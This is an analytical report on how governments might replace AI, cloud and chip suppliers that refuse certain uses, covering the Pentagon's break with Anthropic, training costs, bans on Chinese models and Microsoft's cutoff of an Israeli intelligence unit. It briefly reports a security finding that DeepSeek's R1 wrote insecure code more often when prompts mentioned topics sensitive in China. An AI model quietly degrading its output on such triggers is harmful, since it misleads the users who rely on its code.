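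The Army kept CamoGPT in a smaller role. Thousands of people used it daily for answers based on Army doctrine and training materials, and it could handle some classified information. In January 2026 an Army spokesperson said it was again a research and development tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). For everyday work, the Army now had a separate workspace with more than 23 industry models. The Marine Corps was giving up its older tools, while the Coast Guard kept improving its own system, Ask Hamilton.

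The Air Force closed NIPRGPT two months before the break with Anthropic. Keeping it open would have preserved some experienced staff and a fallback for routine text work, but probably little else, because NIPRGPT ran only on the unclassified network and the Pentagon's problem was on classified ones.

The Pentagon didn't return to this route after the break. In March, Bloomberg Government reported that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives" to Claude. In a remark quoted in eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described putting several language models into "government-owned environments". That is more modest than training a model, which "develop alternatives" could suggest. The government would own the computers, and the vendors would still make the models.

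### Governments that trained their own

Switzerland went further in September 2025, when two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model they had trained from scratch on a public supercomputer. They published the parameters, data and methods under the Apache license. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That would cost $9 million to $13 million at the chip speed and prices used in the next example. Anyone can inspect the model, and it does well in many languages, but its developers never intended it to match the best closed models.

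South Korea has been more ambitious. In August 2025 it chose five teams of companies to build national models, with a planned budget of about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) and a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated two teams. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model contained a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen is open-weight, so Alibaba couldn't have taken the component back. But the Korean government had a stricter standard of independence. It wanted to be able to build the next model without anyone's help, which is much harder than having a model nobody can switch off.

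Singapore, by contrast, went from training its own models to adapting open-weight ones. In December 2023 it announced a S$70 million program to build models for Southeast Asian languages. The first SEA-LION models were small and trained from scratch. The team then adapted Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen. Adapting an existing model is better value for a government that mainly wants a useful one.

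### What a training run costs

Suppose a government wants to train a much larger model than Apertus, using 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to $140 million to $210 million. With 25,000 chips, the run would take almost four months.

The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak, which is fairly optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for Chinese companies that used H800s, a version of the chip with slower connections. The table applies their figures to the same run.

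| Useful share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2 to $3 | 69 million | $140 million to $210 million |
| 40% | $2.74 (October 2026 rentals) | 69 million | $190 million |
| 35% | $1.50 | 80 million | $120 million |
| 15% | $3 | 187 million | $560 million |

A run of this size is large enough to produce a very strong model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as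 Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most."

Reinforcement learning makes the cost of training harder to predict. Chips do less useful work per hour during this stage because the model spends much of the time generating answers. At 10% of peak speed, each operation costs four times as much as at 40%.

Even so, $200 million is only the maximum value of Anthropic's main Pentagon contract. If computing were the only obstacle, dozens of governments could train a model close to Claude.

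### Why the bill understates the difficulty

The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on computing for research. Researchers first run experiments, generate training data and train models that fail or that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. If a government's final run were a similar share of its research computing costs, a run costing $140 million to $210 million would imply a total of $600 million to $2.2 billion.

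That range may be too high for a latecomer, which can skip experiments whose results are already known. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

Staff are another expense. Epoch AI calculates that Z.ai spent $72 million on employees in the first half of 2025, on top of $183 million for research computing. A government would also have trouble hiring. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading laboratories pay experienced researchers. The government could hire a contractor instead, but then it would again depend on a company that might refuse.

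A military's own records, which no vendor can buy, are valuable data for fine-tuning. But they don't replace the trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code that a model needs first, or the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which laboratories design themselves and rarely publish.

Governments probably lack knowledge of training methods more than anything else. According to Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, so a government that copied only the first stage would have missed most of it.

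Laboratories guard this knowledge closely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that they rarely share even basic measurements of how well their first stage of training works. When the testing organization METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold anything "that could accelerate other AI developers".

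Some of the leading AI developers' know-how spreads to others. Researchers change jobs, and a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A government could try the same with a vendor that had refused it. Vendors commonly forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. This is one of the few vendor terms that could still matter to a government training its own model, although a vendor might struggle to detect a customer that collected answers slowly.

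The best models also keep improving, so a government that trained one good model and stopped would fall behind within months. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that goes to serving customers, but the total is more than the $9 billion the White House wanted for the spy agencies' chips.

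A government could afford a smaller program. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025, and its later models are among the best open-weight ones. But those models are free to download, so a government that spent as much to match them would gain little for the forbidden use.

The case for a national program is stronger if companies might stop releasing open-weight models. They release them for commercial reasons, and may change their minds once the models become valuable or dangerous enough. A government that has kept a capable team together could then continue from the last good release without having to start hiring, as a government that has only downloaded models would.

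## Security and origin rules that narrow the choice of vendors

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and US law bars some of them from Pentagon systems. Other rules disqualify suppliers that are foreign, lack security approvals or have fallen out with the government. These rules leave the government fewer substitutes even before any vendor refuses, so they could make a refusal by the remaining vendors more effective. The effect depends largely on how easily the government can waive the rules.

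### American and allied bans on Chinese models

Congress put the main ban in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Secretary of Defense had 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or in which it owns at least 20%, and it bars contractors from using any of this AI in their work for the Pentagon.

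The ban covers DeepSeek's models as well as its app, so downloading the parameters onto an American server doesn't avoid it. It also covers "successor" AI, which the section doesn't define. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the original censored. A contractor that wanted to use R1 1776 would have to guess whether the retraining makes it a different model.

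The act is much weaker on other Chinese companies. It only required Secretary Hegseth to consider issuing guidance against companies that are based in or influenced by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that are on certain US blacklists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on AI from all four countries, but the act's text doesn't impose one. Unless Hegseth has issued the guidance, this section of the act leaves the Pentagon free to use Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM.

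Intelligence agencies have their own rule. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA) gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write initial standards for a ban on DeepSeek on those agencies' systems.

The law firm Freshfields compares the new provisions with Section 889 of the 2019 act, which banned equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Section 889 was stricter in that it stopped agencies from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei equipment even for unrelated work, whereas a defense contractor may still use DeepSeek for its commercial customers.

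Congress may still change these rules. Cooper and Burke reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) that the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the drafts include provisions on AI procurement and on adversaries' AI capabilities.

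Several allies acted before Congress did. Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government agencies at the end of January 2025, Australia ordered it off federal systems and devices in February, and the Czech Republic banned it from public administration in July. These governments worried mainly that DeepSeek's online service would send their data to China. A downloaded copy doesn't have to send anything to its maker, and the Czech cybersecurity agency's warning exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

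### A proposed clause requiring American AI

Since April 2025, the White House has told agencies in its procurement guidance to favor AI developed and produced in the United States. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, tried to make this preference a requirement. GSA's draft clause for all its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited foreign AI systems, including any components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

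Read literally, this would exclude France's Mistral and any American product built on a Chinese open-weight model. Even Gemini might not qualify, because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, objected to the ban on foreign components and wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI, such as tools embedded in ordinary commercial software.

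The draft would also have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Jenner & Block expected this to conflict with vendors' commercial terms, and the clause would have resolved those conflicts in the government's favor. GSA would have cut off foreign suppliers while overriding American suppliers' usage restrictions.

GSA withdrew the broad license in a June 17 revision, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision was still a proposal, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and would bind contractors only once GSA made it final.

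### European rules

European governments worry instead that a foreign supplier or its government might restrict a product they depend on. In May 2025 the European Union created SAFE, a €150 billion program of loans for joint arms purchases. No more than 35% of a product's cost may come from components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. For AI and some other sensitive products, the supplier must also be able to change the design without foreign permission, including by removing components that a foreign company or government has restricted. A weapon that stops working when an American vendor withdraws its model would have trouble meeting this requirement.

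The SAFE conditions apply only to purchases made with the program's loans, so a member state can still buy American AI with its own money. In December 2025, Canada agreed terms for joining the program, so the preference is for trusted partners, not only Europeans.

France applies its restriction to the cloud provider instead of the model. French policy requires commercial clouds that hold the state's most sensitive data to have a certificate called SecNumCloud. The certificate limits each non-European shareholder to 24% of the provider and all of them together to 39%. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology and is controlled by the French defense group Thales, received the certificate in December 2025. American technology can therefore qualify if a French company operates it.

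In October 2025, the European Commission encouraged public bodies to "buy European" AI, particularly open-source models, but no government has to follow this policy.

### Why small firms struggle to get in

Security approval excludes companies that no law bans by name. To get the clearance that classified work requires, a company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, and it has to show that foreign investors don't control it. Anthropic, one of the best-funded start-ups in the world, waited 18 months. Defense One reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through "months of security testing" just for unclassified work. A small company could run out of money while waiting.

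The 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those timelines could make it easier for new vendors to enter. But the act also orders new security standards for AI, which will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts, according to the legal analysis site Lawfare. The standards could make entry harder for new vendors, whereas large vendors already employ people to meet such requirements.

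A small firm can win approval if someone powerful supports it. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, was one of the eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks. A start-up can also run its product inside an environment for which Palantir or a cloud company already has approval, but it then depends on that company's goodwill.

### How many vendors are left?

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model for classified work in December 2026. There is no agreed definition of a near-frontier model, so the count below uses two lists. The broad list has 14 companies that build large general-purpose models, or have raised money to do so:

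- in the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection
- in France, Mistral
- in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax

The narrow list includes only companies whose best model is within about six months of the closed frontier on the published scores discussed earlier. The five are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon.

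| Step | Broad list | Narrow list |
|---|---|---|
| All makers | 14 | 5 |
| Without Chinese companies | 9 | 4 |
| With a route to classified networks | 7 | 4 |
| Without Anthropic | 6 | 3 |

The second row removes all five Chinese companies, although the statute bars only DeepSeek. This doesn't affect the final count, because the other four have no agreements for classified networks and would drop out at the next step anyway. The third row removes Meta and Mistral. It keeps Anthropic, which has its clearance, and the companies with May agreements, which a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) also lists.

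The last row excludes Anthropic because the government itself blacklisted the company. The narrow list then contains OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and the broad list adds SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection. SpaceX's Grok might also belong on the narrow list, but this is doubtful because the Pentagon's technology chief praised its speed more than its ability. Counting it as near-frontier would raise the narrow total to four.

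Even these totals may overstate the Pentagon's options. Amazon signed mainly as a cloud provider, and its own best model barely meets the six-month limit. By September, ChatGPT and Grok were the only replacements that officials described as in use on Maven, according to Vincent.

In another respect, the count is too strict, because a cleared contractor could install an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama on a classified network without the developer's help.

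Anthropic could also become eligible again by winning in court. Its request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

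### What Washington gives up by avoiding Chinese models

A government that rejects Chinese models has to fall back on an open-weight model that is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than China's Kimi, by Raschka's December count. Singapore, whose national model already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, can use Kimi.

The US government has security reasons for accepting this loss. Even on an isolated network, where it can't send data to China, a Chinese model may behave badly in ways that are hard to detect. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet.

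The loss is also small as long as OpenAI and Google are willing to sell, since their models are better than any open-weight one. It would become serious only if the leading American companies all refused the same use. Other governments are more exposed because either the American companies or Washington could cut them off, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's newest models in June. A Chinese open-weight model protects a foreign government against both, so allies have a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app but keep the option of running its models themselves.

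### Do these rules help a vendor that refuses?

The ban on DeepSeek makes a refusal more effective, at least in theory. DeepSeek published R1 under a license with no restrictions on use, so it is the kind of substitute that makes a refusal pointless. If every leading closed vendor refused a use that needed today's best models, the Pentagon would wait about three months for a Chinese open-weight model of that quality and about six for an American one, assuming the gaps stay the same. A ban on all Chinese models would therefore roughly double how long the refusal worked.

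But AGORA's text allows the Secretary to waive the ban case by case for research, for testing, for counterterrorism and "other operational military activities", and for "mission critical functions". The last two grounds could cover almost anything the Pentagon considers important. The Secretary must take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, and the section doesn't require him to tell Congress.

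Past exceptions suggest that the government uses such powers when a rule becomes inconvenient. When the broader Huawei ban took effect in August 2020, the Director of National Intelligence gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver to keep buying low-risk goods and services, such as food and clothing, from companies that hadn't yet complied. In March 2026, a Pentagon memo allowed for continued use of Claude after the phase-out "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The White House then let the NSA keep using Mythos, which is the clearest exception so far for an AI model.

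The memo allows a waiver when the Pentagon has no viable alternative, which is also when a refusal by the approved vendors would hurt it most. An origin rule with a similar waiver therefore gives those vendors less leverage than their small number suggests, because the government can readmit a banned supplier when it has no other option.

A waiver for a Chinese model would be harder to justify than one for Mythos, because the NSA was asking for an American product it already used and whose makers had security clearances. A Secretary who put DeepSeek on a classified network to get around American companies' objections to surveillance would face questions from Congress and probably from his own security staff. The ban is likely to hold when the Pentagon merely wants a use, but much less likely if it believes it needs that use in a war.

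The rules can also remove companies that refuse, and a smaller pool of approved vendors gives a refusing company more power only if it is still in the pool. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, the pool lost the vendor that was insisting on restrictions. The companies that then signed the May agreements had accepted lawful operational use as the standard.

Accreditation probably has a similar effect, though more slowly. A company that spends 18 months and a lot of money qualifying for classified work usually wants military customers, and it has more to lose by offending them. Firms with strong objections to military work may never apply. But the delay also keeps out small defense start-ups that would accept any lawful use, so the net effect is unclear.

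## Refusal by cloud and chip suppliers

A government that has found a willing model maker still needs somewhere to run the model. Models run on specialized chips in data centers, and most customers rent both through a cloud service. The companies that supply the chips, data centers or cloud service could also refuse, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud service.

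### Who supplies each layer

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Estimates of its share range from about 60% to about 90%, depending mainly on how they count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and its rivals.

Data centers have more owners. The research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that the companies with the largest sites held 44% of the world's capacity, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than half of that 44%. Many other companies lease space from landlords such as Equinix.

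Cloud services are more concentrated. At the end of 2025 Amazon had 28% of the market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the second quarter of 2026 the three together had 67%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). The smaller providers are far behind, and CoreWeave, which specializes in AI chips, entered the top ten with little more than 1%.

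Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are the US government's main cloud suppliers for classified work. They share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, and each has a cloud approved for secret and top secret data. The intelligence agencies rely mainly on Amazon's cloud, so a refusal by Amazon alone would hurt them badly.

### Why leaving a cloud takes longer

When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it kept the platform, the data and the cloud. A government that leaves a cloud has to move the model, the platform and the data.

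Copying the data is often the easy part. Suppose an agency has 8,000 terabytes and a line that carries 100 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about a week.

Moving the data over a line a tenth as fast would take about ten weeks. The programs that use the data are harder to move, because engineers often build them around one cloud's databases, access controls and encryption keys.

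Switching suppliers is also harder for classified clouds because companies can't quickly convert commercial sites to classified use. A rival with plenty of ordinary capacity may have none at the secret level.

Accreditation also takes longer for a new cloud than for a new model. A new model changes one component of an approved system, but the cloud provides many of the system's protections, from building guards to disk encryption, and assessors have to check all of them again after a move. An agency with hundreds of systems needs a review for each one.

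Contracting can cause even longer delays. The Pentagon sought bids for a single cloud supplier in 2018, chose Microsoft in 2019, canceled the deal in 2021 after Amazon sued, and signed contracts with its four current suppliers in December 2022. It could now move work between those four without repeating that process.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* described how the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

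Unit 8200's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people. It aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters couldn't tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

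In May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibited the use described in the reports. On September 25, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

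The decision was narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists software, cloud services and AI translation among what the company still supplies to the ministry. The military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of those, and the company declined to answer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

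The unit may have moved its data before Microsoft cut off its access. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* describes up to 8,000 terabytes leaving the Netherlands soon after the August investigation appeared, possibly for Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military and Amazon didn't respond to questions about the transfer. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli military officials who said the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data. The unit had seven weeks between the investigation and Microsoft's decision, which is plenty of time to move the data by the arithmetic above.

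| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Microsoft disabled storage and AI services for one Israeli unit | Microsoft's public statement |
| It was Unit 8200 | Press reports; Smith didn't name the unit |
| The ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used Microsoft's AI services | Microsoft's business records |
| The data included recordings from mass surveillance | Unnamed sources and leaked documents; Microsoft didn't open the files |
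| The data left the Netherlands soon after the August investigation | Unnamed sources |
| It went to Amazon | Unnamed sources, who said only that it might |
| The cutoff did no operational damage | Unnamed Israeli officials |

Israeli officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Analysts cited by Israel Hayom (2025) expected the move to take time and effort. They thought it might make intelligence analysis less efficient for a while but was unlikely to paralyze the unit. Microsoft's summary doesn't confirm where the data went. It mentions only public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor.

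By May 2026 the dispute had spread beyond one unit. Microsoft investigated its Israeli subsidiary's dealings with the defense ministry, the subsidiary's head left, and Microsoft France took over managing the subsidiary, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Globes cited estimates that defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and expected the ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

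Microsoft may still hold sensitive data about Palestinians at a Dutch site. On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate the company. They submitted internal documents that reportedly link data at its Middenmeer site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for some violations.

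### A contract that rules out refusal

Microsoft was free to cut off Unit 8200 partly because it had lost the competition for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government from data centers inside Israel. Israel chose Google and Amazon in 2021. Leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, show that the two companies aren't allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners that The Wire republished. The digital rights group EFF says the companies also reportedly can't deny service to particular agencies, including the military.

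Israel was also worried about foreign courts and governments. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* describes a reported clause that applies when a company hands over Israeli data under a foreign legal order it must keep secret. The clause requires the company to send Israel a payment whose amount indicates which country made the request. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Data centers in Israel reduce that risk.

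In a statement to The Intercept, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that Google's general terms don't cover the deal.

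Even if ministries promise to follow some rules, the reported contract bars Google from suspending service to enforce them. This goes further than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, which doesn't by itself forbid the vendor to stop supplying. Google or Amazon could still break the contract and accept the legal consequences, or a government with power over them could order them to stop service. But neither company could suspend services, as Microsoft did, and claim to be merely applying its terms.

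If the estimates in Globes are right, Israel responded to Microsoft's refusal by moving work to the two suppliers that had reportedly promised not to refuse. It had a substitute ready because it had chosen its cloud suppliers and negotiated these terms four years earlier.

### Are cloud companies harder to get around?

Some people think cloud companies can check governments better than model makers can. Berger argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, so companies that supply the infrastructure for surveillance may be the only effective outside limit on it. There are few such companies, and they can switch off services they run themselves, whereas Anthropic couldn't switch off a copy of Claude inside the Pentagon's network.

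The time needed to leave a cloud gives a supplier less leverage when the customer can move only the forbidden work. Unit 8200 could stay with Microsoft and had to move only one collection of data. Suppose a government's permitted work on a cloud is worth 100, the forbidden use is worth 20, and a rival cloud is equally good. Moving everything costs 30, but moving only the forbidden use costs 3.

| What the supplier refuses | If the government accepts | If the government moves |
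|---|---|---|
| The forbidden use only | 100 | 100 + 20 − 3 = 117 |
| All service, unless the government gives up the use everywhere | 100 | 120 − 30 = 90 |

With these invented figures, only the total refusal works. Microsoft chose a narrow one. A total refusal would have risked all its business with the ministry, along with the cybersecurity work it wanted to continue, and might have harmed people who had nothing to do with the surveillance.

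Cloud companies also know little about what their customers do. Microsoft doesn't open customers' files in this kind of investigation, so it relied on its own records, such as bills and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting based on information that Microsoft could not access. According to a second page from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft says it can't see how customers use its products on their own servers.

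Some Microsoft employees apparently knew more. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, describes engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, who worked directly with the unit. It suggests that Microsoft's first review found nothing partly because the best-informed employees told investigators the least. The law may also forbid employees with a security clearance from telling their own head office about a customer's work. Microsoft has since begun to review how it oversees clearances outside the United States, and now lets staff report concerns anonymously.

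A supplier's willingness to refuse depends partly on how much it would lose by refusing. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total were $500 million, that would be $100 million a year, less than 0.04% of Microsoft's yearly revenue of more than $280 billion. European privacy law, by contrast, was a serious risk, which IHRB says alarmed the company.

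Refusing the US government would be much more expensive. In July 2026 the Pentagon agreed to buy up to $6.99 billion of software from Oracle over as long as ten years, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026). Cloud companies also need permits for data centers and power lines, and they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to IHRB, but it also signed one of the Pentagon's May agreements. Its refusal in Israel is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a similar use by Washington.

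Finally, a government can build its own data center. Storing phone calls requires little advanced technology. At an assumed $30 a terabyte, disks for three copies of all 11,500 terabytes would cost about $1 million. If one rented chip can transcribe 100 hours of audio in an hour, transcribing the 200 million hours would take 2 million chip-hours, or about $5.5 million at October's rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Buildings, staff and software would add substantially to these costs, but a national intelligence agency could afford them.

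One of +972 Magazine's sources said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure. Others said that the military's existing servers couldn't hold so much data. Both can be true, since Azure offered storage immediately and new servers take time to buy and install. The cloud made the program easier to start, but the unit could probably have continued without it. Berger warns that frequent cutoffs may persuade security agencies to stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones.

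A cloud provider's refusal would be harder for a government to work around if the forbidden use needed tens of thousands of the newest chips. An agency can't quickly build a data center for that many, and few companies have that many to rent. Nvidia could also block such a use by refusing to sell the chips.

### Chips already sold

Nvidia has a larger share of its market than any cloud company does of its own, but it gives up most of its control when it delivers a chip. In August 2025 it said its chips contain no kill switches and shouldn't have any. It could refuse to provide repairs or new software, but the chips would keep working with the software they already had.

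Nvidia can refuse to sell a government new chips, but the government can keep using the ones it has. If it replaces its chips evenly over five years, a refusal would affect only 20% of its capacity in the first year. The loss would matter more for frontier models, since Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year and the newest models may need it, as the NSA found with ChatGPT.

A government refused by Nvidia could buy from its rival AMD or rent the chips that Google and Amazon design. It could also get Nvidia's chips indirectly, because Nvidia sells mainly to server makers and cloud companies and often doesn't know who will use a chip or for what. Even the threat of prison for violating US export controls doesn't stop this trade completely. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million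 worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere.

Some members of Congress want advanced chips to report their location, which might one day help a supplier or government disable them remotely. These measures would do little against an intelligence agency, because its classified networks never connect to the public internet.

### How precisely each supplier can refuse

A supplier further from the user generally has fewer competitors, but it also finds it harder to refuse one use without refusing everything.

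| Supplier | What it can see | What it can withdraw | How long a government needs to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Users' requests, if it hosts the model | Hosted access and future versions | About seven months for the Pentagon |
| Cloud company | Accounts, bills and amounts of data | Single services or all of them | Weeks for one set of data, possibly years for a classified environment |
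| Data center landlord | The tenant and its use of power | The building, when the lease allows | Months to years |
| Chip designer | The buyer, often a reseller | Future deliveries and support | Years, but existing chips keep working |

A model maker can train its model to decline requests for help with surveillance. Microsoft could identify suspicious subscriptions but not individual requests. Nvidia can't prevent its chips from processing intercepted calls unless it stops selling to everyone who might pass the chips on. TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, is one step further from the end user.

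Suppliers can compensate for this by working together. A cloud company that promised to enforce the model maker's usage restrictions could check for forbidden uses more closely and switch off access to that model alone. But for classified work, it would need the government's permission to share what it saw, and a government that wanted the forbidden use would have no reason to grant that permission.

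## How many suppliers must refuse

A government needs only one willing supplier, so refusal blocks a use only if every adequate supplier refuses. A supplier is adequate if it has capacity to spare and its model is good enough for the use and can run on the required network.

### The basic calculation

Suppose there are *n* adequate suppliers, and each refuses with probability *p* regardless of what the others do. All *n* refuse with probability *p*ⁿ, so the government finds a willing supplier with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ.

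| Chance that each supplier refuses | 1 supplier | 2 suppliers | 4 suppliers | 8 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

Even if each company is 90% likely to refuse, a government with eight suppliers will probably find a willing one. The chance of finding one would fall below 10% only if each of the eight were almost 99% likely to refuse.

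*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula for people who can each take an action alone, and who each act only if they believe it would be good for everyone. The most optimistic person decides the outcome. In one example, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. AI companies also want revenue, which should make it more likely that one of them accepts.

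Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position remember that their choice matters only if everyone else has declined. An AI company about to accept work that its rivals turned down should therefore ask whether those rivals noticed a harm it missed. This advice won't do much to restrain a company that mainly wants the contract.

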